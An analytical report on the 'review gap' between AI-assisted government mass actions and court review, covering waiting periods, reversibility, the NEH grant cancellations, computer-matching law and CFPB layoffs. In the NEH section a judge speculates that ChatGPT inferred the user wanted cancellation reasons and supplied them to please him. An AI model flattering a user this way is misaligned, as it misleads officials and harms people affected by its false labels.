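# Mandatory waiting periods and reversibility requirements for AI-automated government action

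## The gap between a government action and its review

When a government dismisses an employee, stops a benefit payment or cancels a grant, it can usually expect a court, an appeals board or an inspector general to review the decision. Review takes time, and it often begins only after the action has taken effect. Agencies have long used computers to send notices and change records in bulk. Artificial intelligence (AI) can also help them choose whom to act against and carry out the action, and some legal scholars fear that a campaign of firings or payment stops could be over before a judge has read the first complaint. Remedies under discussion include mandatory waiting periods and rules that steer agencies towards actions they can reverse.

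The review gap is the time between a government action taking effect and the first decision by a reviewer who can stop or reverse it. A waiting period is the time the law requires between notice of an action and the action taking effect. If the reviewer decides before the waiting period ends, there is no gap.

Most of the other vocabulary comes from American administrative law, the rules under which federal agencies operate. An agency action is a decision or step that changes somebody's position, such as a new rule, a dismissal, or the grant terminations that the National Endowment for the Humanities issued in bulk in 2025. Notice is the message telling people what the agency intends to do to them and when. An injunction is a court order that forbids or requires conduct. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending, so it matters most when an agency moves fast. Courts can also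 cancel an action (vacatur) or send it back to the agency to try again (remand). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that vacatur may do harm where an AI system has already handled large numbers of claims, and suggests that remand may work better unless the system has systematically turned away eligible people.

Definitions of an AI agent vary in how much competence they require. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. It distinguishes them from chatbots, which interact only with a user, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a loosely specified task. *Law-Following AI* (2025) uses the term only for systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. To discuss the review gap, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system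 that produces text and also carries out steps in other software, such as sending notices or changing records. Batch processing is an older technique in which conventional software applies one instruction to many records at once.

### Speed, coordination and friction

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda published in Lawfare in May 2026, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter argue that AI systems can decide and act at superhuman speed and in coordination. Courts may therefore lose the chance to forbid unlawful conduct while it is still going on. Injured people would then have to rely on remedies after the event, which are harder to obtain, especially from the federal government, and "may be completely inadequate".

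*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains that liability after the event is a much weaker check on government agents than on private ones, and that legal systems have compensated by acting beforehand, through injunctions, several independent veto points, oaths, supervision and careful hiring. If an agency acts quickly enough, a court has no time to issue an injunction. But speed alone does not defeat a veto point, which holds up an action however quickly the agency could carry it out, and a waiting period works in a similar way.

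O'Keefe and colleagues' argument is a forecast, based on the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive unless somebody adopts measures against it. Their passage on speed cites no campaign that an AI system finished before a court could review it. They concede in the opening of their Lawfare essay that AI has yet to transform how the executive branch functions, whether because of technical limits, bureaucratic inertia or something else. They also expect government to keep adopting software more slowly than business does. But they think systems that already exist or are being developed could cause many of the risks they list.

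Rozenshtein (2025) gives a reason to expect speed to matter, even though presidents have always been able to give orders. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, he argues that the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional". One person cannot supervise some 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Career officials delay instructions, misread them, quietly resist, or do not know what the president wants. Prosecutors and inspectors have to pick their cases because they lack the staff to pursue them all. Rozenshtein claims that AI removes much of this friction, and he asks whether the friction was protecting people.

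The word "always" is too strong, and he names exceptions himself, among them the Supreme Court's rulings on detention after the attacks of September 2001. But the general point still holds. A court that needs two weeks to act is quick enough to review an agency that needs a year, and no statute is needed to make the agency slow.

Goldsmith made two replies in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein. First, he doubted that the US government had the competence to build such systems within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that enthusiasts forget "all the sticky frictions" and that the change might take a long time. He was also content to say that AI differs from earlier information technology in degree. Goldsmith's second reply, which is harder to settle, was to ask why presidential control should count as a loss when voters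 elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Friction slows lawful programmes as readily as unlawful ones. A waiting period would have the same defect, though a legislature could choose which actions it covered and for how long.

### How many actions finish before a court order

A little arithmetic separates the part that speed plays from the part that delay plays. Suppose an agency plans N actions and carries out r of them a day, and a court order comes T days after notice. Without a waiting period, the number complete before review is

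min(N, r × T).

A waiting period of W days holds back the start, and the number falls to

min(N, r × max(0, T − W)).

The model assumes that an agency has 10,000 terminations to carry out and gives notice at the start, and that a court order after 14 days stops all those not yet carried out. These figures and the rates are illustrative.

| Terminations a day | No waiting period | 7 days | 13 days | 30 days |
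|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Suppose an agency plans to send notices to 10,000 people, and a court takes 14 days to order it to stop. If the agency sends 200 notices a day, the order comes in time for 7,200 people. If it sends more than about 714 a day, it finishes before the order comes, and the court can't stop any of the notices. Working faster than that doesn't further reduce the opportunity for review, so whether AI widens the gap depends on how fast agencies could already work.

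Above the dividing line, extra speed does lengthen the waiting period needed to protect anyone, as the right-hand columns show. The period must exceed T − N/r, which is four days at 1,000 terminations a day and thirteen days at 10,000. So a short delay that would protect thousands of people from a slow campaign can protect none from a fast one, and as the rate climbs, the required delay approaches the full time that a court needs. A legislature that based the period on how quickly agencies used to work would probably set it too short.

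Both assumptions are optimistic about the court. If the agency acts without notice, T starts to run only when somebody finds out. If the order protects only the people who sued, the agency can carry on with the rest. A court order also won't halt a running system unless somebody has arranged for it to do so, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically. The court may also never issue an order. The Lawfare essay lists the increased difficulty of winning preliminary injunctions against government policies among the present strains on the American system. Without an order, a waiting period only delays the harm, unless the agency itself reconsiders.

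The essay's other concerns fit the same formula. It predicts that AI systems will resist unlawful orders less than officials do, which would raise r. It also predicts fewer leaks to the press and Congress, and more difficulty tracing online acts to the government body responsible. Either would raise T, because people cannot sue over what they have not discovered or against a defendant they cannot identify. An agency could therefore widen the review gap by becoming harder to observe, even if it acted no faster.

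### What a finished action leaves behind

The formula counts finished actions but does not measure how much it matters that they are finished. An action is restorable if the earlier state can be fully put back, compensable if money or some further step can offset its effects but not fully undo them, and irreversible if nobody can restore or adequately compensate for its main effects. These terms come from computing. *Revisable by Design* (2026) connects them with the "saga pattern" of 1987, a database technique that splits a long transaction into steps and pairs them with compensating steps to run if a later one fails.

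*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full restoration: somebody must have recorded the prior state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without another person's intervention, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. After a dismissal, the personnel file may easily meet these conditions, since a clerk can reset a database field. But the employee has meanwhile lost pay and perhaps taken another job or given up a lease, so the third condition fails and the employee can at best be compensated. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same distinction when it asks designers to describe "undo" by its consequences rather than by the command the software ran.

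Sorting actions into these classes also takes more judgment than the definitions suggest. Waghmare and Sufi rate software tools, not government programmes, on a five-level scale that adds "no effect" at one end and "hard to recover" just short of irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of their draft labels with AI assistance, he approved ratings for 148 tools; 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Because he was checking his own project, the figures are weak evidence of how often independent reviewers would agree, but they do show that the label can change with what the reviewer assumes about outside observers and who can carry out the repair.

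### Five safeguards and their origins

A waiting period would delay a government action for a fixed time after notice. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how injunctions can remain effective when government acts at AI speed, but they do not propose a waiting period. The idea comes from existing law, which requires notice before federal layoffs and a delay before most new rules take effect.

Staged rollout would apply an action to a small group first and extend it only if it passes checks. The nearest proposal, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), would let Congress widen the permitted scale of an AI system as Congress grew more confident in it. This stages the use of the system rather than each action, so an approved system could still act against everyone at once.

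Reversible software would save the earlier state and provide a way to restore it. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks" for AI agents in general, but warn that making actions easy to undo may weaken the incentive to supervise an agent properly.

Protected audit logs would keep a time-stamped record, out of the agency's reach, of what a system did, who instructed it and what data it used. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each contested action an identifier and selectively preserving records once a dispute begins. Keeping the logs outside the agency goes further than that and extends the existing legal duty to preserve evidence.

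A legal presumption against irreversible automated action would require an agency to justify such an action before taking it. O'Keefe comes closest to proposing one. He would ban AI by default in designated high-risk uses, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence, until Congress approves a specific deployment. The ban would depend on the field of use rather than on whether the action is irreversible, although he thinks prior approval matters most where remedies after the fact are limited. A presumption based on irreversibility would borrow from the law of preliminary injunctions, in which courts already consider whether the harm is irreparable.

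Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, expects few new statutes of this kind. He thinks courts will settle most disputes over government AI under existing law, partly because legislators struggle to define what they are regulating. A New York City task force on automated decisions, for example, spent weeks considering whether Excel spreadsheets fell within its remit. A waiting-period statute that covered only AI would not apply to an office that worked from a spreadsheet and a mailing list, even if it sent 714 notices a day.

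## What AI adds to the government's existing capacity for mass action

To act against thousands of people at once, a government has to find the targets, write down reasons, get authority to act, and carry out the action, usually by sending notices and changing records. Batch processing long ago made it fast to carry out the action. It also finds targets quickly if a simple rule can pick them out of existing data, such as every account with an overdue balance or every grant awarded after a certain date. But conventional software can't determine what a document is about. An agency that wants to cancel projects on a disfavoured subject can search for keywords, but someone then has to read the results to see which projects are about that subject.

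Language models can do some of the work of reading files, and can write a sentence of justification for each one. Any gain over batch processing should therefore be mainly in finding targets and writing reasons. Software can't supply legal authority, but it may let a few people act without the officials whose help they would otherwise need.

A good test of this is the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and public humanities projects. The grantees sued and obtained the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony of the people who cancelled the grants.

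### How DOGE cancelled the NEH grants

The fullest account is trial judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on 7 May 2026. National Endowment for the Humanities grants normally go through peer review, staff recommendations and an advisory council before the agency's chair decides. Cancellation was rare: Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for roughly two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, in which grantees had broken the terms of their grants.

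On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and related subjects. They finished by mid-March, in less than eight weeks, and cancelled no grants at that stage.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that Trump had created to cut spending, met the NEH's leaders for the first time. Neither had worked in government before that year or had any experience of running grants. The same day Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million unspent. Fox had already used ordinary batch processing to search grant descriptions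 for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and to sort grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Fox claims that he later discarded that list, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by one of the groups that sued. McMahon nevertheless counts keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to select grants.

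The day after the meeting, Wolfson sent over the staff ratings. Fox submitted the descriptions of grants that staff had marked "N/A" to ChatGPT, using the same prompt each time. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the model to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." The fuller version of the prompt in the council's brief also forbids the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox ran the prompt on 1,162 descriptions without defining DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened the grant applications.

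ChatGPT returned some absurd answers, including "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes and "Yes" for a plan to digitise old medical flap books, on the grounds that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". A keyword search would probably have missed both, since neither description, as McMahon quotes it, contains a term that she lists from Fox's search. The model therefore flagged descriptions that a word list could not reach, but it was often wrong about them. The plastics answer also contained the forbidden phrase "this description", and Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into his spreadsheets word for word.

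McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them to please him. This is speculation, since nobody in her account tested it, and the model sometimes returned "No". It did so for a project on veterans of Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, though a project honouring Chinese American veterans was marked for termination.

Fox then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, which gave him 1,057 grants labelled as DEI. He and Cavanaugh also marked nearly all the Biden-era grants without that label for cancellation. Their lists came to about 1,477 grants. They spared around 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

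Getting authority was the slowest part and involved no AI. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to move fast "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and called the message a "time pressure tactic". The next morning McDonald objected in writing. He argued that where the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, cancelling was unjustified and the funding should continue. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald did not know that the explanations he had been given came from ChatGPT.

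Fox sent the notices himself. He obtained control of a Microsoft email account outside the NEH's official channels and bypassed the office that normally processes grant changes. The notices went out between 1 and 3 April over McDonald's typed name, which DOGE staff had added with his permission. On 3 April Fox reported delivering 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations "tonight", effective 2 April. The text was a form letter with a blank for the application number, of the kind a mail merge fills in. It gave no grant-specific reason, so ChatGPT's explanations never reached the grantees. It also left no waiting period. The version McMahon reproduces took effect on the day it was dated, and in it DOGE claimed that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification process.

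### What the courts restored

The council and two other scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers, and several individual grantees sued on 12 May. McMahon combined the cases and ruled on the plaintiffs' requests for a preliminary injunction on 25 July.

| Date | Event | Days from 1 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | DOGE staff first meet NEH leaders | −20 |
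| 1 April 2025 | Earliest terminations take effect | 0 |
| 3 April 2025 | Last notices go out | 2 |
| 1 May 2025 | First lawsuit | 30 |
| 25 July 2025 | Preliminary ruling for the grantees | 115 |
| 18 December 2025 | McMahon orders the government to produce DOGE's records | 261 |
| 7 May 2026 | Final judgment | 401 |
| 6 July 2026 | Government appeals | 461 |

For the grantees as a group, the review gap was therefore 115 days, or 114 for those whose grants ended on 2 April. The first plaintiffs sued after 30 days, and the court ruled 85 days later. In June, courts in California had already ordered some NEH grants reinstated, so a few recipients waited less. DOGE had taken 22 days to go from its first meeting to the last notice.

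The July ruling suspended the terminations for the proposed class, meaning everyone in the same position as the individual plaintiffs, and barred the NEH from giving the money to anyone else while the case went on. McMahon did not order payment because she believed such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an entry in Clearinghouse's online archive of litigation. The NEH then refused to release further funds while the litigation was pending, according to the Authors Guild's *Industry & Advocacy News*. More than nine months after the ruling, McMahon wrote that the terminations "remain in effect". A court ruling can therefore close the review gap formally well before anything changes for the people affected.

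McMahon made the July ruling without knowing about ChatGPT. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI, the keyword searches or DOGE's selection criteria. It handed over about 3,700 more after she issued an order on 18 December. The grantees had won their preliminary ruling with evidence of uniform notices and the president's campaign against DEI. If they had needed to prove how DOGE chose each grant, the first effective review would have come much later.

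In her final judgment, McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for their viewpoints and their association with the previous administration. She also held that they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had defended the cuts as lawful steps to carry out presidential directives and reduce spending, and had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected that argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government’s chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). She held that an AI system's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them in an official action.

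The judgment restored the grantees' legal position. The government had to rescind the notices and tell every affected recipient. It could not redirect the money because of the cancellations or cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. The judgment did not require immediate payment, decide whether anybody had a contractual right to money, or award damages. The NEH could still end individual grants for lawful reasons.

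It could not restore the time either. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book on a temple theft, and the grant required her to take a year's leave. It was due to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and the judgment came a week after that end date. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, lost a fellowship at another institution because it depended on NEH funding. People can at best be compensated for losses like these.

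McMahon had dismissed the claims about closed programmes and staff cuts in July 2025. The council (ACLS) separately appealed that dismissal to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, with argument set for 29 May 2026. The government appealed the grants judgment on 6 July. On 5 August McMahon ordered 2.5% of the restored funds held back for possible lawyers' fees; the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for 15%. She seems to have expected payments to start, though her order doesn't establish that any had been made. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an undated case page by a legal advocacy group, describes the Second Circuit as still considering the government's appeal.

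### Where AI saved time, and where it made no difference

One view is that AI changes little, because the government could already act in bulk almost instantly. The NEH case fully supports this view as far as sending notices goes. One man delivered 1,208 notices by email in a night. Even that speed was unnecessary, because a clerk mailing 13 letters a day could have sent all 1,477 cancellations within 115 days, before McMahon ruled.

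The view also fits the choice of targets surprisingly well. DOGE cancelled about 420 of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI label, or about 91%. Fox could have produced almost the same list by sorting the grants by award date and removing those about George Washington. If the 1,162 descriptions were all the "N/A" grants among the 1,517 or so that DOGE cancelled or spared, ChatGPT returned "Yes" about 700 times. These grants are the most likely to have been cancelled because of the model, since staff had cleared them. But given how DOGE treated the grants without a label, it would probably have cancelled most of them anyway.

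The label did have one practical effect, which was to limit the grants that McDonald and Wolfson could try to rescue. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI "couldn't be on the ‘keep’ list". ChatGPT applied the label to several hundred projects that the NEH's staff had judged to have nothing to do with DEI, and the agency's own leadership could then no longer save them. The label had this effect only because Fox and Cavanaugh had already decided that their list would prevail over the staff's.

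Cruder actions don't need a list of targets. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending for the president, paused a wide range of grants, loans and other assistance with a single memorandum. A language model would have added little, because nobody had to find individual targets or write individual reasons. A district judge blocked the pause. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that an appeals court later set that order aside because the office had withdrawn the memorandum, which made the dispute moot.

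The opposing view is that AI removes the staff time and the chances to refuse that used to slow down individualised action. This applies Rozenshtein's point about friction to the people who read files. The time saved depends on what kind of review the model is thought to have replaced. If an official needs five minutes to read a short description and write one sentence about it, 1,162 descriptions take 97 hours, or about twelve working days. Fox and Cavanaugh could have shared that work and still kept to their timetable. If an official instead spends an hour on each application, the job takes one person 29 weeks. DOGE plainly didn't do that kind of review, and neither did ChatGPT. The result looked like 1,162 individual assessments but took only as much effort as skimming the descriptions.

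Reviewing a million files at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for forty people. Two newcomers could not do that by hand in three weeks. Without AI, an agency would have to hire or reassign those forty people, and any of them might object, work slowly or call a reporter. AI therefore probably matters most when there are many thousands of files, the decision depends on each file's contents, and the agency can't or won't use a cruder rule. The NEH case involved only about 1,500 grants, and DOGE was satisfied with a crude rule.

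The evidence on refusals is mixed. DOGE's leaders clearly regarded career staff as an obstacle, since Cavanaugh gave foot-dragging as the reason for haste. With ChatGPT, they never had to ask the NEH's programme officers to write reasons for cancelling projects that the staff had just cleared. Those officers might have balked, and they would at least have known about the cancellations in advance. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening". But McDonald, whose refusal mattered most, did object. Fox and Cavanaugh overcame his objection with a bluff about pressure from above and an email account that they controlled, neither of which required a language model.

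ChatGPT was also not acting as an AI agent here. Fox asked it the questions, merged the spreadsheets, worked on the letter with a DOGE lawyer and sent it. An agent that could do all of this would have saved him some days of work before 1 April, but the grantees would not have sued, or the court ruled, any sooner. Shorter preparation does give outsiders less time to hear of a plan and object before it takes effect. In this case they had no time, because they learned of the plan from the notices.

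AI could still lengthen the gap by slowing the courts. McMahon could rule for more than 1,400 recipients at once because DOGE had used one process and one form letter for all of them. The government argued that she would have to examine each grant separately to see whether DOGE had classified it properly. She answered that the accuracy of the classification was irrelevant, because the label alone had marked a grant for cancellation. If each grantee had received a different, plausible letter citing that project's own budget and progress reports, the government's argument would have been much stronger, and the grantees might have had to bring hundreds of separate cases. An agency would need months to write such letters by hand, but a current language model could draft them in an afternoon.

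## Notice periods and effective-date delays already in federal law

The NEH's grantees lost their funding on the date printed on their notices. Federal employees, by contrast, normally get 60 days' notice before losing their jobs when their agency cuts its workforce. When a mismatch between two government databases calls someone's benefits into question, the agency must give that person a chance to reply before it stops the payments. Congress wrote these delays long before agencies had language models, but most still apply when an AI system picks the targets, because they depend on what the government does to people, regardless of how it chose them.

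### How the periods work

A law that sets a waiting period has to specify what event starts the period, whom the agency must notify, what the agency may not do in the meantime, and what happens if it does so anyway. The main federal examples are in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which covers agencies and their staff.

| Action | Provision | Minimum delay | What starts the clock | Whom the agency must tell |
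|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most substantive rules | 5 U.S.C. 553(d) | 30 days | Publication or service of the final rule | The public, or the people the rule binds |
| Major rules | 5 U.S.C. 801 | 60 days | Congress receives the agency's report, or the rule appears in the Federal Register, whichever is later | Both houses of Congress and the head of the Government Accountability Office |
| Reduction in force | 5 U.S.C. 3502 | 60 days | Written notice | The employee and any union; for large cuts, state and local officials too |
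| Dismissal, demotion and similar adverse action | 5 U.S.C. 7513 | 30 days | Written notice of the proposed action, with reasons | The employee |
| Benefit cut based on a computer match | 5 U.S.C. 552a(p) | 30 days, unless the programme has its own period | Notice of the agency's findings | The recipient |

Agencies can shorten or skip most of these periods in emergencies and some other cases.

The starting event matters because an agency in a hurry will want to count from the earliest date it can. For ordinary rules, the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, available from the National Archives, counts the 30 days from the "required publication or service" of the rule. The government once argued that publishing a proposed rule met this requirement, but a federal appeals court disagreed in a ruling available on Justia. An agency therefore can't count the time the public spends commenting on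 a draft toward the 30 days.

Major rules, mostly those expected to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, have a longer delay of 60 days so that Congress can review them. Congress can cancel a rule by joint resolution, and the agency may not then reissue it in substantially the same form. The delay ends early if either house votes the resolution down. If the president vetoes the resolution, the rule stays on hold until one house fails to override the veto or 30 session days pass, even if the 60 days have run out. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on how far Congress has got in its review.

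The Internal Revenue Service must notify a taxpayer before seizing most kinds of property, and a taxpayer who requests a hearing in time can usually delay the seizure until the hearing and any appeal are over. Agencies must also notify a debtor before the Treasury deducts the debt from a federal payment.

The notice periods that protect federal employees are fixed and expire whether or not anyone outside the agency has reviewed the case. Under the adverse-action sections of the U.S. Code, an employee facing dismissal has at least seven days to answer, may bring a lawyer, and receives a written decision with reasons. But the agency that proposed the dismissal also makes the decision, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employment disputes, only after the agency has acted. The 30-day notice period gives the employee time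 to persuade the agency to reconsider, and the wait for an independent decision starts when that period ends.

The U.S. Code also requires a layoff notice to give the employee's ranking against competing colleagues and explain how the agency determined it. An agency can't honestly provide this without ranking people first, so the requirement forces it to do some of the individual work that the NEH form letter skipped. The government's personnel office, OPM (2026), has proposed new reduction-in-force regulations, but a regulation can't override the 60-day notice period that Congress set.

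If an agency ignores a waiting period, someone has to challenge it. The judicial review sections of the U.S. Code let a court postpone an action's effective date when necessary to prevent irreparable injury. They also require courts to set aside agency action taken without following a required procedure, though courts must take harmless error into account. For layoffs, the Merit Systems Protection Board can invalidate a reduction in force that targeted employees personally or had no legitimate reason, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Reductions in Force* (2025). In each case, the action may already be in force while the affected people wait for a ruling, which the waiting period was meant to prevent.

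### The Computer Matching Act, step by step

The closest precedent for a delay on automated action is the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act of 1974. A computer match compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both when they shouldn't, or whose details conflict. An agency might compare a list of benefit recipients with bank records to find people with more savings than the programme allows. Like an AI system that flags suspicious files, a match can identify thousands of people at once, some of them wrongly.

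Before a match can run, the Act requires the agency that holds the records and the one that wants them to sign an agreement. It must state the purpose, the legal authority, the data they will compare, the expected savings and what they know about the accuracy of the records. Each agency involved must have a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, which reviews the agreement and normally requires a cost-benefit analysis. The agreement can't take effect until 30 days after it goes to two congressional committees. It lasts 18 months at most, after which the board may extend an unchanged programme for up to a year. People must be told when they apply for benefits that the government may check their information in this way.

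Suppose a match suggests that a woman on a means-tested benefit has $20,000 in a bank account. The agency may not cut, suspend or finally deny her benefit on that basis until it has independently verified the information. It has to confirm how much money there is, whether she can use it, and when she had it. If the account belongs to her mother and the woman is only a signatory, the case should end at this step.

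If the agency still thinks she is ineligible, it must send her its findings and tell her that she can contest them. It must then wait until the programme's deadline for a reply has passed or, if there is no deadline, until 30 days after it sent the notice.

In the formula given earlier, verification lowers r, the number of cases an agency can finish in a day, and the notice sets W, the waiting period. Lowering r is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone filing a lawsuit. But the Act requires "investigation and confirmation of specific information" and does not explicitly require a person to do it, which nobody needed to spell out in 1988. An agency could now argue that a second AI system had verified the first one's findings. If a court accepted that, most of the effect on r would disappear, though the 30-day wait would remain.

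The waiting period also has weak points. A programme's own deadline replaces the 30 days even if it is shorter, and the Act sets no minimum. The ban on cutting the benefit ends when the recipient's time to reply runs out, and the Act doesn't require the agency to answer her objection first, though a programme's rules may. A Data Integrity Board can waive verification if the match yields only a person's identity and the amount of benefit another agency pays, and the board is highly confident in the data. An agency can also act during the notice period if it decides that waiting might harm public health or safety.

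Agencies largely enforce these rules themselves. An agency must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe that the recipient is ignoring the verification and notice rules. The head of each agency chooses the members of its board. If the agency has an inspector general, that person must be on the board but cannot chair it. If a board rejects an agreement, the director of the Office of Management and Budget can still approve it after finding it lawful, cost-effective and in the public interest. That approval takes effect 30 days after Congress is notified.

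Someone whose benefit an agency cuts too early can sue under the Privacy Act. She can recover her losses, with a minimum of $1,000, if she proves that the agency broke the rules intentionally or wilfully. The Act expressly provides for court orders only to correct records or hand them over, so to keep her payments going during the case, she would probably have to rely on courts' general power to review agency action.

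### What counts as a match

The Act applies only to a "computerized comparison" of two or more automated systems of records, or of one such system with records from outside the federal government. The comparison must concern federal benefits, debts arising from them, or federal personnel and payroll records. If an agency used a language model to look for likely fraud in letters stored in one of its own databases, the Act would apparently not apply. If the model checked a list of benefit recipients against their social media posts, the Act could apply, because the posts come from outside the government.

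The Act also defines "individual" to cover only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not protect students or workers on temporary visas, or organisations such as charities and universities. Fox's use of ChatGPT at the NEH fell outside the Act for at least two reasons: he did not compare two systems of records, and most of the notices went to organisations.

Congress has added to the exclusions. They cover most uses of tax information for tax administration, background checks for security clearances, and, since 2010, matches by the Department of Health and Human Services or its inspector general to find possible fraud, waste and abuse. That last exclusion removes the delay where an agency is especially likely to want to stop payments in bulk. The narrower exclusion for criminal law enforcement applies only after an agency has opened an investigation of a named person, so searching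 everyone's records for suspects doesn't qualify.

The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* notes that the Government Accountability Office found that agencies interpreted the Act's scope differently, and attributed this partly to unclear guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. A provision of the 1988 law states that nothing in the amendments authorises a national data bank combining different agencies' records on individuals, or direct links between their systems. This prevents an agency from citing the 1988 amendments as permission, but the agency can still argue that another statute allows it to link its systems.

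The dismissal and layoff periods avoid most of these arguments because they apply when an employee loses a job, whatever method the agency used. An employee laid off in a reduction in force is entitled to notice whether the agency used a spreadsheet or a language model. Because the Computer Matching Act covers a specific technique, Congress had to define it and then keep adjusting the definition. For a new waiting period, "before an agency stops a payment" would be a safer trigger than "before an agency uses AI to stop a payment".

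### The CFPB layoffs of April 2025

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crash to police consumer finance. On 28 March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that the bureau's new leaders were trying to dismantle it unlawfully, and she barred them from laying off its staff. On the evening of Friday 11 April, an appeals court relaxed her order to let the bureau lay off employees it had judged, after a "particularized assessment", to be unnecessary for its statutory duties.

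The following Thursday, the bureau announced that it would lay off 1,408 employees, more than 80% of its workforce, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *CFPB’s Latest Layoffs Halted in Setback to Shutdown Effort* gives a figure of up to 1,483. According to the legal news site Law Dork, the employees' last day was to be 16 June, 60 days after the date on the notices. Their union and the other plaintiffs filed an emergency motion at 6.02 that evening. Jackson held a hearing at 11 the next morning and suspended the layoffs the same day, 59 days before anybody was due to leave, so there was no review gap for the jobs themselves.

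The bureau planned to cut off the employees' computer access at 6 p.m. on the day of the hearing. The 60-day rule forbids an agency to "release" an employee without notice, but it doesn't require the agency to let that employee keep working. Without email or internal systems, most of the staff would have stopped doing the bureau's work two months before they left its payroll. Jackson barred the cut-off too, hours before it was due. She feared that "there will be no agency standing" by the time she could consider the merits.

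Her order doesn't mention AI. The bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, declared that he and two other lawyers had assessed which employees it could do without. If the three had split the 1,408 assessments and spent five minutes on each, each lawyer would have needed about 39 hours, which is just possible between a Friday night and the following Thursday. But a former member of the layoff team, writing under a pseudonym, said colleagues who raised the court's requirement were told that "all that mattered was the numbers". The layoffs would have cut the office that handles consumer complaints from about 135 people to eight, and its chief of staff said nobody had consulted its managers.

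Jackson suspended the layoffs because the bureau's evidence was thin and it had acted quickly. She had not yet decided whose account was right. If the bureau had produced a plausible AI-written assessment of each employee, the 60 days would have been even more useful, because the plaintiffs would have needed time to show that the assessments were a sham.

Luck and earlier work did much to speed this ruling. Jackson already had a case before her, had heard two days of testimony and had an injunction in force. The NEH grantees had no existing case to build on, and a 60-day waiting period would have expired 55 days before McMahon's first ruling. A deadline might have led them to sue faster and McMahon to rule faster, but a 60-day notice period can't be counted on to outlast an ordinary lawsuit.

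A series of court orders kept the CFPB employees in their jobs after June. A panel of the appeals court later threw out Jackson's injunction, partly because it thought employment disputes belonged in the civil service system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026). The full appeals court then took over the case and heard it in February 2026. In late March the government offered a revised plan, and on 19 June the court refused to let the bureau carry it out immediately. The court sent the case back to Jackson with no deadline, according to Cai's *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* (2026).

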